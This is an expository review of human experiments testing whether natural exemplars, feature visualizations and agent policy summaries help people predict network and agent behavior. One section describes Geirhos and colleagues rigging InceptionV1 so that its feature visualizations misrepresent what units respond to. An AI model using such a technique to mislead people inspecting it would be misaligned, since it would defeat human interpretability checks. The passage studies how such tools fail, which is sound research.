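# Human-subject studies of whether examples help people predict network and agent behavior

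## What these experiments ask people to predict

Researchers often explain what a neural network or a trained software agent does by showing examples. For one part of an image-recognition network, they show the pictures to which that part responds most strongly, and for a game-playing program, they show a few clips of its play. They assume that a person who has seen these examples will know roughly what to expect in other cases. A small number of experiments test this assumption directly. Participants study the examples and then predict how the network or agent will respond to something new, and the experimenters count how often they are right.

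### Units and the images that activate them

An image-recognition network passes a picture through a stack of layers, each containing many units. A unit is one channel or one neuron. Its response to a picture is a single number, called the activation, and a larger number means a stronger response. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the picture, a channel produces a grid of numbers, one per position, and the average of the grid is the channel's activation.

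A natural exemplar is a real photograph that strongly activates a unit. To find natural exemplars, researchers run every image in a dataset through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and keep the few images with the highest activations. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) takes its exemplars from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

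A feature visualization is a synthetic image made to activate a unit in the network strongly. Borowski's group tested the method from *Feature Visualization* (2017), which starts from random noise. Because the network is differentiable, the computer can calculate whether slightly increasing or decreasing each pixel's value would raise the unit's activation. It adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the activation, recalculates, and repeats. Without further constraints, this produces fine-grained patterns that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person.

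Practitioners therefore regularize the image, meaning they add constraints that push it towards something more natural. Some penalize fine-grained variation or blur the image at each step. Others randomly shift, rotate or rescale it before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Still others search only among images that a separate generative model can produce. This last approach gives the most photograph-like results, but it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the generative model.

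It is debatable whether dataset photographs or optimized images should explain a unit better. If the photographs that most activate a unit all show aeroplanes against blue sky, they cannot reveal whether the unit responds to the aeroplane or to the sky. An optimized image could, in principle, because optimization adds only what raises the activation. *Feature Visualization* gives this separation of causes from correlates as the main reason to use synthetic images. But an optimized image usually shows one extreme case. In the same article, one unit's visualization looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Further visualizations, made to differ from one another, suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur texture, and the dataset images were broadly consistent with this (one showed a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour). Another unit responded to cats, foxes and car bodies,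 a range that no single picture would show.

### Agents and policy summaries

An agent is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment. At each moment the environment is in a state, such as the positions of all the pieces in a game. The agent picks an action, the state changes, and the agent may receive a reward. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Many agents also estimate the total future reward from taking each possible action now and following the policy from then on. This estimate is called the action value, or Q-value.

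Most environments have too many states for anyone to inspect a policy state by state. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, proposed showing people a summary instead. They define a policy summary as a list of k pairs, each consisting of a state and the action the agent takes there, and the problem is to choose good pairs. One method, HIGHLIGHTS, picks the states where the choice of action matters most according to the agent's own Q-values. Used alone, this criterion can fill a summary with near-duplicates. For example, a summary of a search-and-rescue robot might repeatedly show it avoiding collapses but never show what it does in a fire or in poor visibility. Amir's group therefore also considered how well a summary covers the range of states and how likely the agent is to encounter them.

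A policy summary and a row of strongly activating images both show a few cases chosen by a rule from a very large set. The viewer has to infer how the agent or network behaves in the other cases. The rule often favours extremes, such as the highest activations or the most consequential decisions, so the viewer has to reason from an unrepresentative sample.

How people do that reasoning is largely unknown. A viewer of the rescue robot might try to infer the robot's goal and predict its actions from it, or she might simply learn which actions go with which kinds of scene. In earlier computational work, Amir and colleagues had found that the reconstructed policy was often poor when the learner reasoned differently from how the algorithm choosing the examples assumed. How people reason from images is also unclear. Borowski and colleagues reviewed their own trials and reported that they were often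 surprised that participants had found the correct image, and could not identify how they had done so.

### Forward simulation and its counterfactual variant

The standard test is forward simulation, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. It comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that researchers judged interpretability largely by a sense that "you'll know it when you see it", and they listed experiments that could measure it instead. In forward simulation, a prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. For example, if a network labels a photograph of a cat "fox", the correct prediction is "fox".

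That detail affects study design, since a participant who knows the subject can score well by assuming that the model is usually right. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, included equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong in their study of text and tabular classifiers. The same problem arises with agents, because someone who plays the game well may predict a competent agent's move without learning anything from the summary. It mostly doesn't arise with a unit inside a network, because there is no true answer about what the unit should respond to.

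Hase and Bansal also objected to three earlier studies because they tested people on the same items that the explanations described, where an explanation can reveal the output. Experiments on units avoid this by using separate sets of images. Participants see reference images as the explanation and judge new images, called query images.

Counterfactual simulation concerns changes to an input. As Doshi-Velez and Kim define it, the person sees an explanation, an input and the model's output, and must say how to change the input to get a specified different output. Because open-ended answers are laborious to collect, Hase and Bansal altered the input themselves and asked participants what the model would now do. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) applies the same idea to units. Participants see two manipulated images and choose the one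 they think activates the unit more strongly. The reasoning is that anyone who understands what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict how changing the image will affect the response. The test is demanding because a person can learn that a unit responds to pictures of dogs without learning which part of the dog matters.

Doshi-Velez and Kim placed both tests among evaluations that use real people on simplified tasks. They kept a separate category for experiments in which, for example, doctors use an explanation to help make diagnoses. A good score in forward simulation is therefore evidence that people can predict the model on the kind of case tested, but not that they can find a fault in it or decide when to rely on it.

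### Why prediction and not opinion

People's answers about whether an explanation helped may measure something else, though asking them is much easier than testing their predictions. Hase and Bansal collected both kinds of data from 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" and also predicted the model's output on an altered input. Hase and Bansal did not detect a relationship between the ratings and correct predictions. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy as a rating rose from 4 to 5 ran from −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points for film reviews and from −2.6 to +5.3 for records about people's income. These intervals are wide enough to include an effect of five points per step, which would be quite useful, and Hase and Bansal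 noted that they had not shown that no association exists.

In a more recent study of images, too, people's confidence did not show which models' features they understood. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six vision models using sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in a network's activations that a second network finds. People describing the features were most confident, on average, about those from the model DINOv2. Yet DINOv2 ranked last both on whether people could point to where a feature was active in a new image and on whether different people described a feature alike. Its lead in confidence was small, since the six models' averages all lay between 3.38 and 3.68 on a five-point scale.

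People who have seen the same thing also differ in their opinions of it. When Borowski's group asked participants how intuitive they found certain feature visualizations, the ratings varied widely and averaged near neutral. Subjective reports can still be useful. Amir and colleagues recommend recording confidence alongside predictions to see whether confidence matches accuracy, since a summary that leaves people confident and wrong is arguably worse than no summary.

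### Chance, baselines and the size of an effect

Many of these experiments use a two-alternative forced choice, in which the participant sees two options and must pick one. In experiments on a unit, the options are usually two query images, and the participant predicts which activates the unit more. Chance is 50%. (The "binary forced choice" in Doshi-Velez and Kim's list is a different task, in which people pick the better of two explanations.) The format is quick and rules out vague answers, but the score depends heavily on the pair, since two very different images are easier to tell apart than two similar ones.

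Chance is a poor estimate of how well people do unaided, because they may know the game or notice that one picture is more striking than the other. A no-example baseline measures unaided performance by having other participants, or the same ones at another time, do the identical task with no explanation. In Borowski's experiment, such participants scored close to 50%, but results elsewhere may differ. In Hase and Bansal's study, where the tasks had two possible answers, average accuracy before any explanation was already about 63% on text and 71% on tabular data. However, those participants had already seen the model's predictions on sample cases, so examples were part of the baseline. In the experiments on exemplars and policy summaries, the examples are the treatment.

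Two measures express how much an explanation adds. Write a for accuracy with the explanation and b for accuracy without it. The gain over baseline is a − b, in percentage points. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, define "explanation utility" in just this way, as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it, on inputs kept back for the test. The share of headroom divides the gain by the room that was left for improvement:

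(a − b) / (1 − b)

In a hypothetical experiment, participants predict with 80% accuracy when they see examples and 60% when they don't. The examples raise accuracy by 20 points, which is half of the 40-point improvement that was possible.

Under a strong assumption, the second measure is the fraction k of trials on which the examples settle the answer completely. The assumption is that the examples do nothing on the remaining trials, where people fall back on their baseline accuracy b. Then a = k + (1 − k)b, and solving for k gives the formula above. In the invented experiment, the examples would settle half the trials and participants would get 60% of the other half right, for a total accuracy of 50% + 30% = 80%. With real participants, the examples probably give partial help on some trials. The measure also becomes erratic when the baseline is close to 100%.

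Whether accuracy is compared with chance or with a measured baseline can change a conclusion. Colin and colleagues reran a forced-choice task for two networks, replacing the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently because the task also shows weakly activating images, which participants could use to rule out the wrong answer. With strongly activating reference images, earlier work had found accuracy of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Measured from the new baselines, the gain is 27 points for ViT-B/32 and 23 for ResNet-50, which Colin's group treats as a reversal of the ranking. As a share of the possible gain from baseline to 100%, however, the two networks are nearly equal,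 at about 57 or 58%.

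## Natural images against synthetic images for predicting a unit's response

Borowski and colleagues tested how informative feature visualizations are about units in the middle of a network. They included natural example images as a simple baseline, which they expected the purpose-built visualizations to beat. But in both experiments, people predicted the network's responses more accurately from the natural images.

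### What a participant does

In each trial, a participant looks at images for a single unit of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. The right side of the screen shows up to nine reference images that activate the unit strongly, and the left side shows up to nine that activate it weakly. The references are either all synthetic or all natural. The two query images in the middle are always photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and the participant has to pick the one that activates the unit strongly. The numbers 1 to 3 appear with each query, so a single click records both the choice and the participant's confidence in it. There is no time limit. After the participant answers, a green frame appears around the correct image.

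Participants probably learn little about a particular unit from this feedback, because the next trial is about a different one. But they can learn how to approach the task, and lay participants said afterwards that the feedback had helped them learn new strategies.

The "weakly activating" references are the images with the lowest average activation for a unit. Borowski and colleagues measured activation before InceptionV1 replaces negative values with zero, so these averages can fall well below zero. The weak references can therefore look like the opposite of the strong references rather than like a random assortment. For one unit in an early layer, the strong and weak reference photographs seemed to differ in whether their stripes ran horizontally or vertically.

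The natural images came from the two ends of each unit's ranking of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. In displays with nine references of each kind, the weak query was one of the 20 lowest-ranked photographs, and the strong query ranked between 91st and 110th from the top. A coding error had narrowed the pool from the intended 200 photographs to 110. Different participants saw different photographs for the same unit, which makes the averages depend less on a few particular pictures.

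Some trials checked whether people were paying attention. In these, one query was a copy of a reference image, so the answer was obvious. Participants missed 2 of 180 such trials in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second.

### Ten experts and three conditions

Experiment I had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks. Each judged 45 units three times: with synthetic references, with natural references and with no references. The researchers drew 36 of the units at random, spread evenly over nine layers, and picked the other nine because they looked easy to interpret. Because every participant did all three conditions, differences in ability between people cannot explain differences between conditions. Participants might have remembered something about a unit from an earlier condition, even though the query photographs were new, so half saw natural references first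 and half saw synthetic ones first.

Participants were right in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic references and 92 ± 2% with natural ones, against a no-example baseline of close to 50%. On the trials they got right, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references and reported high confidence much more often.

The figures after the ± sign are two standard errors of the average across participants. This gives roughly a 95% confidence interval for a large sample, but the range is a little too narrow for ten people. More importantly, the error bars reflect variation between people, not how much the averages would change with a different sample of 45 units.

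Participants predicted more accurately with natural references in most layers, but Borowski and colleagues found exceptions among single units, for which they had only ten answers per condition. For one unit, four of the ten participants were right with synthetic references and nine with natural ones. For another, in the last of the nine layers, four were right with natural references and nine with synthetic ones. The researchers thought the references in the harder condition were too diverse for people to see what they had in common. Natural references are therefore the better guide on average, but synthetic images may work better for a particular unit.

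### The number and kind of references

Published visualizations often show a single strongly activating image, sometimes several, and occasionally weakly activating images as well. Experiment II compared these practices with 23 participants and 80 units, varying whether people saw one or nine references of each kind and whether they saw weakly activating references at all. Each participant did 20 trials for every combination of display and image type. The table gives the results for the displays with the most and the fewest references, alongside those of Experiment I.

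| Experiment and references shown | Natural | Synthetic | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: nine strong and nine weak | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% | 10 |
| II: nine strong and nine weak | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% | 19 |
| II: one strong | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% | 9 |

(The abstract gives 65% for a single synthetic image and the main text 64%.)

People predicted the unit's response more accurately with natural reference images than with synthetic ones in all four displays. Accuracy tended to rise when the display had more reference images and when it included weakly activating ones, though some of the individual differences were not statistically significant. From the barest display to the fullest, accuracy rose by 18 points with natural images and by 8 with synthetic images. People who saw one natural image did about as well (73%) as people who saw eighteen synthetic images (72%).

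One possible reason is that extra photographs differ in background, lighting and subject, so each one helps a viewer rule out features the unit ignores. Extra synthetic images differ because the optimization includes a term that pushes them apart. Borowski and colleagues suspected that this term, along with settings they had not tuned to each layer, made some of the images for early layers less clear than they could have been.

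Weakly activating references help because they let people answer by exclusion. Some participants said that if they could see that one query belonged with the weak references on the left, they chose the other, and they didn't need to know what the strong references had in common. The fullest display therefore measures how well people can tell the two ends of a unit's range apart, which is easier than knowing what activates it. Colin and colleagues' control with images from the middle of the ranking suggests the same for other networks. The participants' remark led the researchers to vary the display in Experiment II. With one strong reference and no weak ones, natural images still led by about nine points.

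Accuracy with synthetic references fell from 82% in Experiment I to 72% in Experiment II, although the display was the same, while accuracy with natural references hardly changed. The use of lay participants is unlikely to explain the drop, since they did about as well as experts. Experiment II could have lowered the score by using a largely different set of units, without the nine hand-picked ones, or by giving people less time to get used to each display. The drop is larger than expected from the error bars, so the direction of the difference between natural and synthetic references is more reliable than its size.

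### Experts, lay people and hand-picked units

Of the 23 people in Experiment II, ten were experts and thirteen were lay people. The task was explained to the lay people as finding a computer program's "favorite images". Borowski and colleagues had expected the experts to do better but found no significant difference (p = .44). If the two groups were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up 44% of the time.

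That is weak evidence that the groups are equal, though it makes an enormous effect of expertise unlikely. The test statistic, F(1,21) = 0.6, corresponds to an observed difference of about a third of a standard deviation in people's scores. The 95% interval runs from roughly half a standard deviation in one direction to 1.2 in the other. If participants' averages had a standard deviation of five percentage points, for example, a true difference of six points would be compatible with the data.

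The same participants gave much firmer evidence on the main comparison, between natural and synthetic references (F(1,21) = 230.2, p < .001), because each worked with both and so served as their own control. Experts and lay people both did better with natural references, and the researchers did not detect a difference between the groups in the size of this advantage. The researchers also split the experts by how well they knew feature visualization. With synthetic references, accuracy fell with experience in Experiment I and rose with it in Experiment II. Such opposite trends might be expected from noise, since some subgroups contained only one person.

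Critics of feature visualization have worried that the images in publications come from unusually clear units. Experiment I also found no significant difference between nine hand-picked units and randomly chosen ones. Accuracy was slightly higher for the hand-picked units, but not significantly so with natural references (p = .59) or synthetic ones (p = .18). These tests had little power, because with nine hand-picked units per condition a single answer changes a participant's score by 11 points, and with natural references there was little room for improvement above 92%.

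When the researchers combined the two reference types, performance was better on the hand-picked units (p = .035). They concluded that any effect of hand-picking is small. This seems fair, but a small effect is not the same as no effect, and nine units are too few to say much about hand-picking in general.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, a later paper by largely the same group, somewhat eases the concern about the small number of participants. Before running their main study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, the researchers repeated the comparison there with some of the original units, and natural reference images again helped people more than synthetic ones. The result is therefore less likely to depend on the laboratory or on who took part, though the repeat did not test any new units.

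### Do natural references have an unfair advantage?

The query images are photographs, so natural reference images resemble them in ways that synthetic ones cannot. A participant might match a query to the references by the type of animal or the general look of the scene, without working out what the unit responds to.

Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave two replies. First, people who want to explain a network mainly want to know how its units behave on natural inputs, so natural queries are the right test. Second, if synthetic images isolate what a unit is sensitive to, as supporters of feature visualization claim, those images should have helped people make better predictions about photographs.

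These replies make a convincing case that someone who wants to predict which photographs will activate a unit, and can use only one kind of reference, should usually look at other photographs. But they don't establish whether the photographs helped people understand the unit or merely made matching easier. On their project page, Borowski and colleagues describe the task as asking which of the central images is more similar to those on the right.

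Matching would often work because the strong references and the strong query come from the same narrow range of the same ranking. If the references all show aeroplanes against blue sky, the strong query probably does too, and a participant can pick it without knowing whether the unit responds to the aeroplane or the sky.

There is some direct evidence that visual similarity predicts people's answers in this kind of task. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used LPIPS, an automatic measure of how similar two images look, to predict human responses from a later experiment on another network, ResNet-50. The predictions reached an AUC of up to 0.71 for units in early layers (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). LPIPS uses no information about the unit except which images the experimenters chose to show, so similarity probably explains part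 of people's success, at least in early layers, though an AUC of 0.71 leaves a good deal unexplained.

The objection would be weaker if both queries were altered copies of one photograph, because the scene would then no longer reveal the answer. It would also be weaker if the strong and weak queries showed the same kind of object. The experiments of Borowski and colleagues met neither condition, so their result is best read as a comparison of two aids to prediction.

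### What extreme queries do to the result

The researchers chose extreme queries to estimate the best performance that people could reach with each kind of reference. The strong query was in roughly the top 0.2% of photographs for its unit and the weak query in the bottom 0.04%. Two photographs drawn at random would usually produce much closer activations, so we can't assume that people would order them correctly 92% of the time. Borowski and colleagues gave the same warning about their figure for synthetic references and suggested testing closer pairs as a next step. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) later extended the task to many more models, and the choice of queries matters there too.

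Less extreme queries could widen or narrow the gap between natural and synthetic references. People were already close to 100% with natural references, so the easy task may hide part of their advantage. But a strong query from further down the ranking would have less in common with photographs from the very top, so natural references would lose some of the help they give through plain similarity.

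Extreme queries also leave some behavior untested. A unit might respond at 70% of its maximum to something that appears in none of its highest-ranked photographs, and a participant could score perfectly in this task without learning about it.

### How the network processes synthetic images

The gap might arise because people find synthetic images hard to read, and a few participants did call them exhausting to understand. Another possible explanation is that a feature visualization can activate a unit through a different path in the network than photographs do, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues argue in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023).

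Geirhos and colleagues first built networks in which feature visualization deliberately misrepresents what a unit responds to in photographs. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced by the optimization process, with 99.49% accuracy. They then connected the classifier to a new unit, which copies an existing unit that responds to feathers when the input is a photograph and one that responds to donuts when the input is synthetic. Feature visualization of the new unit therefore produces a donut, even though the only photographs the unit responds to are those of feathers. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

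Borowski's participants judged a network that nobody had tampered with in this way, so a check on an unmodified InceptionV1 is more relevant. The check uses last-layer units, each of which stands for one known class, such as "cat". If a visualization of the cat unit shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should produce much the same pattern of activations in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat. The researchers measured this similarity in each layer with a rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations. They rescaled the result so that a score of 1 means a visualization resembles photographs of its class as closely as those photographs resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

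The similarity score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations for a synthetic cat were about as similar to those for photographs of cats as the activations for a photograph of a pizza were. Strongly activating photographs do not have this problem, because the network processes them like any other photograph.

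An anonymous reviewer asked whether the visualizations scored badly because they look unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using two other sets of photographs as the baseline, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Two photographs of the same class from these sets still produced more similar activations than a visualization and a photograph did, except in the last few layers. Either looking unlike the training data is not the cause of the low scores, or synthetic images differ from that data far more than photographs of new classes do.

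If the same thing happens for other units, it could explain why people predicted less well from synthetic images. A participant who sees a swirl of fur-like texture looks for the photograph that best fits it. That strategy fails if the swirl activates the unit through a combination of earlier units that photographs rarely activate together. Consistent with this account, Borowski and colleagues observed that their synthetic images almost always activated the units about ten times as strongly as the natural exemplars did. When they stopped the optimization early to match the activations, the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

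The explanation remains unproven. Geirhos and colleagues tested visualizations of last-layer units for ten classes, whereas Borowski's participants judged units in intermediate layers. Synthetic references also raised accuracy far above chance, so what they show must overlap with what activates units in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues' check did not involve people, so it cannot distinguish this explanation from the simpler one that people find synthetic images hard to read. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to test whether people do worst on the units whose visualizations the network processes least like photographs.

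*Don't trust your eyes* also contains a mathematical argument that applies to both kinds of reference. Suppose someone knows exactly which images give a unit its highest and lowest activation, and must say whether a new image falls nearer the top or the bottom. Along a path of images from the lowest to the highest, one unit might stay at its minimum until halfway and then climb, while another might climb to its maximum by halfway and stay there. The two units have the same extremes, but the midpoint image gives the first its lowest response and the second its highest, so a person who knows only the extremes cannot tell which unit she is looking at. The researchers prove that the same difficulty arises for neural networks in general, and point out that a handful of top-ranked photographs does not remove it.

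The theorem is compatible with the 82% and 92% results because it rules out only a guarantee that holds for every possible unit. People may still predict the responses of many actual units correctly, especially when the queries are as extreme as the references. But Geirhos and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance which units those are.

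## Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues showed people two copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy activated a unit more strongly. Because both copies showed the same scene, participants could not choose between them by subject or background. Reference images raised accuracy by only seven or eight percentage points, and synthetic references helped about as much as photographs.

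### The claim under test

Synthetic images might help people separate causes from correlates. In a popular example, dog eyes nearly always appear in dog faces, so photographs of dogs may not show whether a unit responds to the eye or to the whole face. A synthetic image with eyes and no face would settle this. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people gain this kind of insight by asking them to predict the effect of covering part of an image with a square. On their project page, they thank Chris Olah, the first author of *Feature Visualization*, and others whose comments on their previous study prompted this one.

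*Feature Visualization* places the available methods on a spectrum. Weak constraints on the image avoid misleading correlations but produce unnatural pictures, while strong constraints produce realistic pictures but may let the correlations back in. The method that Zimmermann and colleagues tested lies between these extremes, so there was already some reason to doubt that its images separate causes from correlates as cleanly as the argument for optimization suggests.

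### The trial and the five conditions

For each trial, the researchers took one of the 20 photographs, out of about 600,000 from ImageNet, that most strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1. They made two copies and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each, or 16% of the image, with the average color of the hidden pixels. In one copy they put the square where it left the unit's activation as high as possible, and in the other where it left the activation as low as possible. The participant saw the intact photograph above the two copies and had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

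The instructions explained this with an invented example in which the reference images contain bird-like shapes and the photograph shows a bird, a dog and some water. One copy of the photograph has the bird covered, and the other has the dog covered. The right answer is the copy in which the bird is still visible. To avoid technical terms, the researchers asked which image the machine "favored". Real trials were often harder.

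Each participant worked in one of five conditions. The synthetic condition used nine feature visualizations as references, and the natural condition used nine strongly activating photographs. The mixed condition combined five photographs with four synthetic images. The blurred condition used the same photographs as the natural condition, but blurred everything except the square region that best preserved the unit's activation. The researchers expected the blurring to help by showing participants which part of each photograph mattered. The fifth group saw no references and served as the baseline.

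323 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk took part, and the results include only the 250 who passed every quality check, 50 per condition. The checks excluded people who failed more than one of three obvious trials, always clicked the same side, or went through the instructions or the whole experiment too quickly. Each of the 250 judged 18 units, two from each of nine layers, and received no feedback during the main trials.

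One of the checks makes the baseline harder to interpret. Participants with references had up to five attempts to answer a block of four practice trials perfectly, and could not continue unless they did. The group without references did not have to pass this check, because the practice trials had no obvious answer for them. Some of the advantage of the groups with references could therefore come from more practice and stricter selection.

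### A small gain, whatever the references

People without references were right in 60 ± 3% of trials (ranges are again two standard errors). With synthetic references, accuracy was 68 ± 4% according to the published abstract and 67 ± 4% according to the main text. Accuracy in the natural, mixed and blurred conditions was 66% or 67%. All four groups with references did significantly better than the group without, but they did not differ significantly from one another.

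A gain of seven or eight points means between one and one and a half more correct answers in 18 trials, or 18 to 20% of the possible improvement. The four kinds of reference had similar averages, but the comparison is imprecise because different people worked in each condition and their abilities varied. The difference between any two averages has a margin of error of roughly five points, so synthetic references could be somewhat better or worse than photographs. But a lead as large as the ten points that natural references had in the earlier laboratory study (92% against 82%) is unlikely.

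The researchers repeated that earlier task on Mechanical Turk with 130 people per condition. Accuracy was 84 ± 3% with natural references and 65 ± 3% with synthetic ones. All nine units in the repeat were also among the 18 in the occlusion experiment. Natural references therefore led by 19 points when the queries were different photographs, but by about zero when both queries came from the same photograph. This is what one would expect if natural references had helped people mainly by resembling the correct query.

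A less interesting explanation is that the occlusion task is too hard for anything to help much, which would shrink any real differences between references. The blurred condition gives this some support, because its references showed people which region mattered and those people still did no better than the others.

To estimate the best that people could do, the two first authors did all the trials in all five conditions. They knew how the squares had been placed and saw the same query images several times, but were only one to six points more accurate than the crowdworkers. Misunderstanding or lack of effort among the crowdworkers therefore can't explain much of the low accuracy. The crowdworkers also took about four to nine seconds per trial, and longer when they had references. But two people are a small sample of experts, and researchers who interpret feature visualizations every day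 might do better.

### Rules that need no references

People without references were already ten points above chance, probably because some parts of a photograph are more likely than others to drive a unit. Zimmermann and colleagues tested four simple rules that someone could follow without knowing anything about the unit:

- choose the copy whose center is less covered;
- choose the copy in which the main object is more visible;
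- choose the copy whose square hides the more uniform region, such as a patch of blue sky;
- choose the copy whose square hides the region that people are less likely to look at, according to a model of human gaze.

Of the rules of thumb, the main-object rule and the uniform-region rule did best, both at 63%. People who saw references did only about four percentage points better than that.

The comparison is even less favorable if the main-object rule is scored by majority vote. Three of the researchers had labelled every trial by hand, and the 63% is the average of their separate scores. They had no clear joint answer in 58 of the 180 trials, often because the photograph had no obvious main object, and the analysis used random choices where the labels were unclear. With the majority vote of the three labels, the rule reached 70 ± 2%, slightly above the participants' average with any kind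 of reference. But a majority vote cancels some individual mistakes, so pooling the participants' answers might also have raised their accuracy.

To see whether people used similar strategies, the researchers compared their choices trial by trial. They used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The highest values were about 0.40, which corresponds to two people choosing the same copy in 70% of trials if chance agreement is 50%. Participants who saw unmodified photographs agreed with one another more than those who saw only synthetic images, perhaps because people are used to photographs and notice the same things in them.

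Of the four rules, the one based on human gaze agreed best with participants' choices, so participants tended to pick the copy that left the eye-catching part visible. That is a reasonable guess about an image classifier, but participants could make it without learning anything about the particular unit.

### Easy units, hard units and small differences

Accuracy averaged 67% but varied widely between units. For most units it was close to chance or slightly above, and for a few it was much higher. One easy unit, in the eighth of the nine layers, seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern that was plainly visible in both the references and the queries. For one unit in the second layer, people did clearly worse than chance, so their expectations were systematically wrong. Accuracy usually depended more on the unit than on the kind of reference. It also varied a good deal between photographs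 for the same unit, but much of this may be noise because only five people saw each set of photographs in each condition.

Some trials were hard because the two squares had similar effects. The researchers measured this as the difference in activation between the two copies, divided by the activation of the intact photograph. This relative difference varied widely, even though they had placed the squares to make it as large as possible. People tended to be more accurate when the difference was larger, especially for units in one of the two branches tested in InceptionV1, which has several parallel branches in each layer.

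A wrong answer is therefore stronger evidence of misunderstanding in some trials than in others. If one square removes most of the activation and the other removes almost none, a person who picks the wrong copy has probably misunderstood the unit. If both squares remove about the same amount, even someone who understands the unit well may have to guess.

### Is this causal understanding?

Someone who says a unit responds to dog faces, but can't predict that hiding the face will lower the activation, does not understand the unit very well. Participants also could not usually succeed just by recognizing the class of object, because the reference photographs seldom had the same ImageNet label as the query.

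A correct prediction does not prove that a person knows the cause, as the simple rules show, and knowing the cause may not help with this task. In the dog example, a square that covers 16% of the picture will often hide the eye together with much of the face, so someone who thinks the unit responds to eyes would choose the same copy as someone who thinks it responds to faces. The experiment is therefore poorly suited to testing this distinction, which supporters of feature visualization use as their example. It works better for causes and correlates that lie far apart in the picture, such as an aeroplane and the sky around it.

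Texture causes a different problem. If a unit responds to fur and fur fills the photograph, no single square will remove much of it. A square also cannot separate properties that occupy the same place, such as the fur's color and texture. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit how precisely they could cover what drives a unit, and they suggest trying more complex interventions in future work.

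A plain square might also change how the network processes the rest of the picture. The researchers compared the network's five most likely labels before and after covering part of each image, and the two sets overlapped for 97.8% of the images. This suggests that the square did not greatly disrupt the final classification, but the comparison did not directly test the intermediate units that participants judged.

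Every query was one of the photographs that activated a unit most strongly, and the squares could only hide parts of it. The experiment therefore shows little about what people know about weaker responses, or about things that would lower the activation if they were present. *What is Missing?* (2026) is about neurons that activate when a concept is absent. The photographs that activate such a neuron most strongly would usually lack the concept already, so there would be nothing to cover.

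The same paper treats a feature visualization as an intervention that replaces the entire input with the image that maximizes the unit's activation. Covering a square of a photograph is a far smaller intervention. A person could know what the maximizing image looks like and still not know which part of an ordinary photograph contributes most to the activation. The low scores are therefore evidence that people do not easily infer the second from the first, but they don't show that a feature visualization contains no causal information.

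In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) intervene without covering any pixels. They raise or lower a sparse autoencoder feature inside the network's representation and decode the result back into an image. They argue that when categories differ only in fine detail, the visible changes reveal what a feature represents more clearly than the samples that activate it most strongly. Viewers see the effect of the intervention directly, whereas Zimmermann's participants had to infer it from the references.

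### A newer method on deeper networks

The poor result for synthetic images might be due to the particular method used to make them. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) noticed that on newer and deeper networks this method produced images full of fine-grained patterns that people could not interpret. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, they reused the occlusion task to compare that method with their own, MACO.

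MACO relies on the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. An image x is then

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

where r contains the magnitudes, φ contains the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. The older method changes both r and φ to raise the unit's activation. MACO fixes r at its average over natural photographs and changes only φ. Fine-grained patterns can't take over, because their total strength never exceeds what is typical of a photograph. Fel and colleagues chose to optimize the phases because people recognize objects mainly from phase. They can also add a transparency mask, which fades the parts of the image that the optimization affected least.

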